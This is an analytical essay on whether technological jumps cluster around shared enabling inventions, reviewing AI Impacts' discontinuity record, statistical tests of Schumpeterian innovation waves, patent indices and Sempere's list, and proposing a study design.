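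Grace noticed unevenness over a longer timescale, with seven of the nine robust events since 1900 happening by 1960. If nine events fell at random between 1900 and 2019, at least seven would land in the first half about one time in ten, so this could easily be chance too.

Even if the excess of close pairs is real, shared inventions do not explain it. Rocketry connects the R-7 and the pellets, but the jumps in each of the other four pairs share no enabling invention.

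### The argument over Schumpeter's waves

Fourteen events are too few to settle much. Economists have tested a similar idea on much longer lists of "basic innovations", such as railways and cars, which replaced horse-drawn carriages instead of improving them. Their interest goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1939 that capitalist economies grow in waves of about fifty years, and that radical innovations start each upswing by creating new industries.

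*Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (Kleinknecht, 1987) describes the economist Simon Kuznets's objection to Schumpeter. Innovations would have to come in bunches to produce waves in a whole economy, and Kuznets objected that Schumpeter had neither shown that they did nor convincingly explained why they should.

In 1975 Gerhard Mensch presented a list of basic innovations that were concentrated in the depths of depressions, in the 1880s and 1930s. To explain this, he argued that firms ignore radical ideas while their existing products are profitable, and risk trying them only when profits have collapsed and they have no better option.

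In 1981, Clark, Freeman and Soete questioned whether the source for Mensch's list was representative, and how he had selected and dated the cases. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, adds that the book Mensch relied on was never meant to be a representative sample and covered inventions more than their first commercial use. Clark, Freeman and Soete later accepted that innovations might bunch in certain periods, but saw no evidence that depressions triggered this.

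Kleinknecht tried to reduce the influence of any one person's judgement by combining Mensch's list with two others. The lists had 133, 158 and 170 entries. The two later lists were compiled independently of each other and overlapped only modestly, which suggests little agreement about what counts as a basic innovation. Kleinknecht counted an innovation three times if it appeared in all three lists, because he considered such cases the safest.

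He then divided the years since 1861 into periods in which he expected many or few innovations. He took the boundaries from an earlier study of economic growth and moved them back by 12 years, on the theory that innovations come before the growth they cause. For each pair of neighbouring periods he calculated:

t = (difference between the average yearly numbers) ÷ √(variance 1 ÷ years 1 + variance 2 ÷ years 2)

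The variance measures the yearly scatter within a period, so a large t means that the averages differ by more than that scatter would explain. The test also worked on the individual lists. In Haustein and Neuwirth's list, the average was 0.86 innovations a year from 1861 to 1881, 1.76 from 1881 to 1901, 0.81 from 1901 to 1927 and 1.44 from 1927 to 1962. Each of the three changes had a probability of about 2 per cent or less of arising by chance. Kleinknecht concluded that there was little evidence of waves before the mid-nineteenth century, but that two had occurred since.

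Another economist, Solomos Solomou, had tested some of the same data and found only patterns that random shocks could produce. Kleinknecht attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of periods, since Solomou had applied Mensch's narrow clusters to a list with broad waves. Kleinknecht took his own boundaries from other data, so they were not entirely arbitrary, and moving them by a few years made little difference. But Silverberg objects that dividing a series in this way may simply pick out stretches that happened to be busy or quiet.

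Silverberg also considers the t-test unsuitable because it assumes that yearly counts roughly follow a bell curve, whereas most years have zero, one or two basic innovations. The number of innovations was also rising over the long run, and a test for bunching has to remove that trend first.

Kleinknecht's weights cause another problem, because they have an effect like counting one innovation several times. If every innovation counted three times, the average yearly number would triple but the variance would be nine times as large, so the series would look bunched even if the innovations were random. His tests on separate lists avoid this problem, so they are better evidence.

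### More variation than random events would produce

The natural standard of comparison for yearly counts is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a given average rate. If the average number in a year is μ, then:

probability of exactly j events = e^(−μ) × μ^j ÷ j!

In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their average. When the variance is larger, the series is overdispersed, with more very busy and very quiet years than independent events would produce.

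For example, the 16 decades from the 1850s to the 2000s contain 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1 robust jumps. The mean is 0.875 and the variance is 0.92, a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.05. At the scale of decades, the jumps look almost exactly like a Poisson process, although 14 events are too few to rule out moderate bunching.

The lists of basic innovations are long enough for a stronger test. Silverberg and Lehnert found that the rate of innovation grew by 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, depending on the list. A growing rate produces overdispersion by itself, because later years have higher counts than earlier ones. After they allowed for this growth, the overdispersion was much smaller but still significant.

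Silverberg and Bart Verspagen then built a new list by combining two of the older ones, counting each innovation once and using the earliest date when the sources disagreed. They compared Poisson models with negative binomial models, which allow the variance to be larger than the average:

variance = μ + a × μ²

The negative binomial model becomes an ordinary Poisson process when its parameter a is zero. A negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted significantly better than Poisson models with the same trend or a more complicated one, so innovations bunched more than independent events would.

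*Breaking the waves* (2003) also tested whether innovations came in regular waves, with busy periods recurring at fixed intervals, and whether one innovation set off others, so that a burst made more innovations likely afterwards. It found neither pattern. It concludes that only the weakest form of the clustering hypothesis, overdispersion, has support, and that writers on long waves had claimed more than the statistical evidence could support.

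The course notes *Negative binomial regression* explain that overdispersion can arise in two ways. The underlying rate may vary for reasons the model leaves out, or one event may make further events more likely. The rate could vary because a war paid for several unrelated machines, or because the person compiling the record knew one decade better than another. We would expect the second kind, sometimes called contagion, if an enabling invention led to new devices in several fields.

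Silverberg and Verspagen's tests found no knock-on effects, which counts against enabling inventions as the cause of the bunching, at least if their effects follow fairly quickly. Slow, irregular effects, like the spread of electric motors through factories, would be much harder for these tests to detect.

### A search for cycles

In *Cycles in basic innovations*, the econometricians de Groot and Franses (2005) used the list that Silverberg and Verspagen had compiled but reached a different conclusion. The list covers the 213 years from 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year. They modelled the expected number in each year as a rising trend combined with several regular waves. They tried cycle lengths from 1 to 66 years, one at a time, then put the five that fitted best into a single model: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years.

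In this combined model, the cycles of 5, 24 and 61 years were highly significant, with probabilities below 1 per cent, but the cycles of 13 and 34 years were not, with probabilities of 11 and 34 per cent. De Groot and Franses still kept all five because changing the length of any one of them did not improve the fit.

These probabilities are hard to trust. The best few of 66 cycle lengths will usually fit reasonably well even in random data, and retesting them on the same years does not correct for that selection. The model is also Poisson and does not allow for the extra variation that Silverberg and Verspagen had found. If the counts vary more than the model assumes, chance fluctuations will look too much like real cycles. And 213 years contain only three and a half cycles of 61 years, which is very few to establish a regular rhythm.

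The cycles also had no stable relation to the economy. When de Groot and Franses added them together, the low points in innovation before about 1850 matched the low points of the long economic waves. From 1883 onwards, the high points in innovation matched those economic lows. The later pattern resembles Mensch's account of depressions, but the earlier one contradicts it. Silverberg and Verspagen's finding of irregular bunching seems better supported than five regular cycles.

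### Waves in patents

Patents offer a way to avoid hand-picked lists of innovations, or at least to use a list picked by someone else. Kleinknecht used R. Baker's collection of about 1,000 important British patents on 363 items, from the addressograph to the zip fastener. The patents for new products showed the same two waves as the lists of innovations, though less clearly. Patents for new manufacturing processes followed a different pattern. Kleinknecht expected weaker waves because a patent marks an invention, which may come some time before anyone sells the product, but the result still depends on separating product patents from process patents.

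A newer method removes most of the personal judgement by having a computer compare the wording of each American patent with earlier and later ones. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?*, a highly innovative patent should be unlike anything before it but similar to what came after, because later inventors adapted it. The researchers count how many such patents people filed each year.

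*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) presents an index that starts in 1840 and has three main waves. Electricity and transport drove the first, in the 1880s, when Smil also placed his peak. Chemicals and electricity drove the second, in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communication have driven the index since 1980.

The patent measure shows which technologies were behind each wave, so it is more informative about shared inventions than a list of dates. Electricity contributed to two waves some forty years apart, which fits the slow spread of the dynamo. But the method could exaggerate the bunching. A patent scores well only if later patents resemble it, so a field that suddenly attracts many inventors will tend to produce many "breakthroughs" at once, including some that would have looked ordinary in a less active field.

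The waves in patents also do not match the robust jumps. The only robust jumps within the waves are the Eiffel Tower, the George Washington Bridge, the yttrium superconductor and the Burj Khalifa, and none of these came from the technologies that drove the wave at the time. The two tightest groups of jumps, in 1858–1866 and 1956–1957, fall outside all three waves. A period can apparently produce many important inventions without many jumps in the metrics that AI Impacts followed.

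### What dates can show about shared inventions

Silverberg points out that much of this research tested a claim that Schumpeter had not made. Schumpeter thought that a radical innovation could set off a swarm of imitations, improvements and related innovations. Researchers instead tested statistically whether unrelated radical innovations tend to arrive at the same time. His theory did not require this, since a single innovation could start a wave if it was radical enough.

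A cluster of jumps is much more like Schumpeter's swarm than a coincidence of unrelated innovations. Silverberg thinks the economist Carlota Perez describes the idea better, as connected systems of technology. Examples include the electrical innovations between the 1870s and 1900, and electronics from the late 1930s to the 1970s, which went from valves to transistors to integrated circuits.

Overdispersion in the counts does not prove that innovations share an enabling invention, because ten related innovations in one decade produce the same count as ten unrelated ones. Innovations can also share an invention without overdispersion, since a system of related innovations that unfolds over thirty or forty years may produce no visible bunching.

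*A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, by Silverberg and Verspagen, describes one way that innovations could cluster both in time and among related technologies. The model represents possible technologies as positions in a space, where similar technologies are neighbours. In simulations, innovations clustered in both ways, and the more radical ones clustered more. The model shows that clusters could form without a fifty-year rhythm in the economy, but not that the historical ones formed this way.

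Another difficulty is that the lists give the dates of innovations, not of their effects. Silverberg and Lehnert found that the number of innovations predicted productivity growth well, but only with a lag of 20 to 30 years. In another of their models, innovations arrived at random at a constant average rate, but the simulated economy still went through long fluctuations, typically of 40 to 60 years, because new technology spread slowly through investment. The economy can therefore move in long waves even if innovations do not bunch in time.

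A more direct test would first group the jumps by enabling invention, on technical grounds, and then check whether jumps that share an invention are closer in time than those that do not. Among the 14 robust events, only six pairs share an invention and belong to different metric families. One pair is the R-7 and the pellets. The other five are drawn from the Great Eastern, HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower and the George Washington Bridge, which share structural iron and steel.

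The gaps within these six pairs are 0, 29, 31, 42, 71 and 73 years. Their median is about 37 years, compared with 58 for the other 85 pairs. Shared inventions would produce a difference in this direction, but six overlapping pairs are hardly enough to test this, and iron and steel probably did not cause all of the jumps in their group. Without the pellets, no two robust jumps that share an invention across families are less than 29 years apart.

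## What the choice of trends hides

In the AI Impacts record, jumps that share an invention are usually decades apart. But the record covers only 38 trends, and the researchers did not choose them to follow one invention through its different uses. If an invention caused jumps in ten fields and the researchers measured only one of those fields, the record would show a single jump. Clusters could therefore be rare in this sample even if they were common in history.

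### How trends entered the record

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggested jumps. To find them, the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, talked to people they knew, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for data on measures closely related to each case. In the project's made-up example, somebody reports that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997. A researcher would look up the strength of hooks over time, along with their yearly cost and the number of fish one hook can catch.

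All three measures concern fishing. If the hooks were stronger because of a new alloy, the alloy might also have improved needles and springs, but the procedure gave nobody a reason to check. The project's list of measures that a new cotton gin might affect is just as narrow. All eight entries, from cotton ginned per minute to injuries among workers, concern cotton.

The project's requests for help also encouraged people to think about one measure at a time, since one graph was enough to answer each request. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, entries for the bounty would ideally include a series of results on "a particular metric". *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes a similar research brief, under which volunteers would find a technology that might have jumped on any metric and then collect data for that metric.

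About fifty suggestions remained unfinished, and the researchers left out many because they found no relevant data. Leaving these out probably reduces the chance of finding clusters more than the chance of finding single jumps. People keep careful records of tall buildings and fast aircraft, but seldom of what a task cost before and after a new machine arrived. An enabling invention such as the dynamo may mostly affect costs and factory output, which few of the 38 trends cover.

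### Leads among the unfinished cases

In February 2020, AI Impacts published a list of 23 unfinished cases, two of which repeat others. The researchers had not looked into most of them. One is the time a submarine can stay under water, where nuclear power may have caused a jump. The first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, so nuclear fission might have caused jumps in two very different metrics ten years apart. Ten years is a long gap for a cluster, but the closest robust pair with a shared invention is 29 years apart once the doubtful pellets of 1957 are removed.

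Another lead is the proximity fuse, which makes a shell explode near an aircraft without having to hit it. It reportedly at least doubled the number of aircraft shot down per shell in the Second World War, though AI Impacts did not know the earlier trend. The best-known type bounced radio waves off the target, as radar does, so radar and the fuse could be a related pair from the war. The list also includes audio compression, video compression and the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into frequencies. Compression uses closely related mathematics, but the transform became widely known in 1965 and the supposed jump in video compression came around 2003.

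Such leads often turn out not to be jumps when somebody collects the data. According to a reference book, a helium-cooled infrared detector had 10,000 times the sensitivity of uncooled ones. AI Impacts found at least four detectors in between, spread fairly evenly, so the helium-cooled detector was not an abrupt improvement. The researchers did not check whether the first cooled detector had been a jump, because they had no strong reason to suspect one. That was a sensible use of time in a search for jumps, but it means the record could easily omit jumps that nobody suspected.

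### Metrics that are too close

The researchers also avoided metrics "very close to metrics we already know contain discontinuities". Leaving out near-copies of a known metric loses nothing.

Whether the rule also excludes real spread depends on what "close" means. Two metrics can be close because a single machine sets the record in both, as a tall tower does in several rankings of height. They can also seem close because anyone who knows about a jump in one would expect a jump in the other. AI Impacts justifies the rule by saying that a close metric would probably jump too, which applies in both cases. A researcher who knew how fission had changed explosives might expect a jump in submarine endurance and think it not worth measuring, even though such a jump is the most useful kind of evidence for a study of clusters.

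The rule probably excluded very little in practice. Submarines stayed on the list of unfinished cases, and the researchers did not record closeness as the reason for leaving any of those cases unfinished. They also included several near-copies, such as the rankings of tall structures, which are much closer to each other than bombs are to submarines. People may have dropped some ideas before writing them down, but AI Impacts has published no list of those.

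### What a random sample would miss

A small sample can miss clusters even if nobody excludes anything. Suppose there are 1,000 eligible metrics, and researchers pick 21 of them at random, one for each broad area in the record. An invention makes K of the 1,000 jump at about the same time. Then:

chance of picking exactly j of them = C(K, j) × C(1,000 − K, 21 − j) ÷ C(1,000, 21)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. If the invention affects ten metrics, the chance of picking none is 80.8 per cent and the chance of picking exactly one is 17.5 per cent. The remaining 1.7 per cent is the chance of picking at least two, the minimum for a cluster.

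| Metrics that jump, out of 1,000 | None in the sample | One in the sample | Two or more in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.8% | 17.5% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 33.7% | 38.0% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 10.7% | 25.5% | 63.8% |

If an invention affects ten metrics, the sample will usually include none of the jumps it caused. When the sample does include any, about nine times out of ten it includes only one, which looks like an isolated jump. An invention would have to affect about 79 of the 1,000 metrics to have an even chance of at least two of its jumps appearing in the sample, and that is a large number even for an invention as widely used as electricity.

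The sample is more likely to include a cluster if history contains several such inventions. With ten inventions, the sample would include a cluster about 16 per cent of the time if each affected ten metrics, and about 96 per cent of the time if each affected fifty. A random sample of this size could therefore show that very broad inventions are rare, but it would provide almost no evidence about inventions that affect only ten metrics.

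### What a search for jumps should have found

AI Impacts looked for jumps rather than sampling trends at random. One could argue from this that clusters are rare, because a search aimed at jumps should also find more of the jumps that belong to clusters. If clusters were common, the researchers should have found some.

To see how strong this argument is, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 imaginary metrics contain a jump from any cause, and that one invention caused the jumps in ten of them. A random sample of 21 metrics would include about two with jumps. But 20 of the 38 trends in the AI Impacts record have at least one jump, and the same proportion of 21 would be 11. If researchers draw those 11 at random from the 100, the chance of including two or more of the invention's ten is about 30 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for a random sample of 21 from all 1,000.

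If five such inventions caused half of all the jumps, the chance of finding at least two jumps from the same one would be about 89 per cent. The number of metrics with jumps is a guess, and a larger number would lower these chances. If 200 metrics had jumps instead of 100, the 30 per cent chance would fall to about 10 per cent. But the calculation makes it unlikely that a handful of inventions caused most of the jumps at nearly the same time.

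The researchers also had opportunities to follow one jump to another, because they noted the circumstances of each jump and found some new candidates while investigating old ones. But they found no convincing group of jumps that shared an enabling invention and happened at around the same time.

The calculation assumes that the researchers drew at random from all the metrics with jumps, but they worked from separate suggestions in scattered subjects. Each suggestion led them to other measures of the same activity. This would have produced plenty of jumps but few pairs from different uses of one invention. The bias towards jumps could therefore make jumps look too common and clusters too rare. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, but that bound does not apply to how often jumps cluster.

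At first, the search was not very good at finding single jumps either. An earlier AI Impacts page described jumps of more than ten years as rare and counted about five verified examples, while the later record has 63 events. Grace wrote that she had once taken the difficulty of finding good cases as evidence that few existed. Better suggestions then arrived, and the researchers found many jumps where they had not particularly been looking. Part of the increase comes from more systematic measurement, which also picked up unremarkable cases, and only 15 of the 63 events are robust. Still, the researchers initially missed most of the jumps they were looking for, so they could easily have missed clusters, which they were not trying to find.

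### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere took his 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its editors had no obvious reason to prefer technologies that jumped, so the 50 are probably a fairer sample than AI Impacts' suggestions. He found a big jump in 12, a medium one in 9, a small one in 11 and none in 18. He could also include technologies whose progress nobody has measured over time, but he had to rely on his own judgement instead of data.

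Some of his judgements differ between tables. His main table gives the transistor a big jump and the diesel car a medium one, but a second table in the same collection reverses these ratings. His dates are also uncertain. He dates the jump in radar to 1934, but counts it because of how fast radar developed during the war. He dates the jump in rockets to 1888, the year of the de Laval nozzle, which speeds up escaping gas and raised the efficiency of rockets from 2 to 64 per cent. But Gustaf de Laval designed the nozzle for steam turbines, and rocket builders adopted it only in the twentieth century.

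Apart from printing in 1450, the big jumps fall between 1850 and 1984. Three of these 11, in spaceflight, radio and the transistor, are dated 1957. If 11 dates were drawn at random from those 135 years, the chance that at least three share a year would be about 0.9 per cent. Sempere attributes the jump in radio to the fall in price when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so by his account two of the three jumps share an invention.

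This group is a weak example of a cluster. The transistor is itself the enabling invention, so the group includes only one effect on another technology, the price of radios. Sempere's entry for the transistor also refers to the MOSFET, the type later used in computer chips, whereas transistor radios had been on sale since 1954 and used an earlier type.

The MOSFET came up again when Sempere posted his list in the comments on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate about how abruptly AI is likely to advance. One commenter doubted that the MOSFET was a jump, because it was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor and needed years of further work. Another dated it to 1959 and cited figures from the economist William Nordhaus, in which the growth of computing power per dollar hardly changed at that time. Apart from the three jumps in 1957, Sempere's dates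 are well spread out. The 11 modern jumps include only four pairs within ten years of each other, three of them from 1957, whereas chance would produce about eight.

Sempere had posted the list because people in the debate kept mentioning a 5 per cent chance of a jump, whereas 12 out of 50 is 24 per cent. One commenter accepted 24 per cent as reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought the chance much lower for the question about AI. Another explained that the figure covers a technology's whole development, while the debate was about a jump at one particular moment, when AI becomes generally intelligent. The same objection applies to clusters. Even if two technologies have each had a big jump since 1850, that is little evidence that they jumped together. Two dates picked at random from those 135 years would fall within five years of each other about 8 per cent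 of the time.

Other replies questioned the causes and dates of particular jumps. Sempere had suggested that European printing improved so quickly because Chinese printers had developed the technique for a much harder script. A commenter answered that European and Chinese printers almost certainly had no contact, and that Gutenberg's way of casting type had no Chinese precedent. The commenter thought cheap paper from water-powered mills had been important. Sempere marked his explanation as probably wrong. The jump still happened, but anyone who used that explanation to group jumps by invention would probably have put this one in the wrong group.

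For cryptography, Sempere chose the one-time pad, a code that is unbreakable if each key is random and used only once. A commenter preferred a method from 1976 that lets two strangers agree on a secret key even while someone listens in. The pad is decades older, so the choice could affect whether the jump in cryptography coincides with jumps in other technologies.

These disagreements are hard to settle because the list does not specify metrics. The big jump in aluminium was in price, the one in cars was in the speed of manufacture, and petroleum "took off" around 1850. Use of a product can rise very quickly when people switch to it from something else, even if it is only slightly better. Without a metric, one cannot tell whether two jumps belong to the same metric family.

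Sempere did notice that some technologies led to advances in other fields. He wrote that the polymerase chain reaction, a 1980s method of copying DNA, had made possible DNA evidence in trials, HIV tests and the study of ancient DNA. He described automation as a "field which generates discontinuities in other fields". But his table has one row for each technology and no place to record jumps it caused elsewhere. So although his list is better evidence than the AI Impacts record on how common jumps are, it is hardly better on whether they cluster.

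### A study that could settle the question

Grace listed a more random sample of trends among the topics for future work. Such a sample would give a fairer estimate of how often jumps occur, but starting with the inventions would be a much more efficient way to look for clusters. If an invention affected ten of 1,000 metrics, researchers would have to measure more than 160 metrics chosen at random to have an even chance of finding at least two of the ten.

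Researchers would first list enabling inventions on technical grounds, without checking whether any record had jumped. The list would have to include inventions that nobody associates with sudden change. For each invention, specialists would name the uses it ought to have improved, and the researchers would pick ten metrics at random from different families. For DNA copying, these might include the smallest sample from which a laboratory can identify a person and the time it takes to diagnose an infection. Some metrics should be costs, which a search based on ready-made data will tend to miss.

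The researchers would then publish the metrics and the rules before collecting any data. The rules would specify how to draw the earlier trend, how large a jump must be and how close in time two jumps must come. The researchers would do best to measure size against the usual scatter around each trend instead of in years. Several time limits, such as 10, 25 and 50 years, would make sense because electric motors took about half a century to transform factories. Several people could judge each graph with the labels and dates removed, without knowing which invention it was supposed to reflect.

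The record would include every result, including those for metrics with no jump or no usable data. The earlier tally of inventions that AI Impacts tracked with more than one metric is a small version of this, but it has only seven additional metrics, and the researchers chose them after deciding which invention to study.

A comparison group would show how many jumps to expect without the inventions. For each invention, the researchers could pick metrics from the same countries and years that the invention could not have affected. A war or an economic boom would probably cause more jumps in both groups, while an enabling invention should cause more only in the metrics it could affect. If each comparison metric had a 10 per cent chance of a jump in any decade, and the researchers followed ten potentially affected metrics for each of 20 inventions, they would expect about 20 jumps in the decade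 after each invention appeared, even if the inventions had no effect. If the metrics were independent, chance alone would produce 28 or more jumps only about 4 per cent of the time.

That would mean collecting 200 series, more than five times as many as AI Impacts collected over several years, plus another 200 for comparison. A smaller study could follow five metrics for each of eight inventions. Four jumps would be expected by chance, and about eight would be needed for a convincing result, so the study could detect only a strong effect.

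If the larger study found an excess of jumps within ten years of the inventions, that would mean clusters are real and the choice of trends has hidden them. An excess only within 50 years would mean that enabling inventions cause jumps in several fields, but seldom close together. No excess at all would mean that clusters are probably rare in history as well as in the record.
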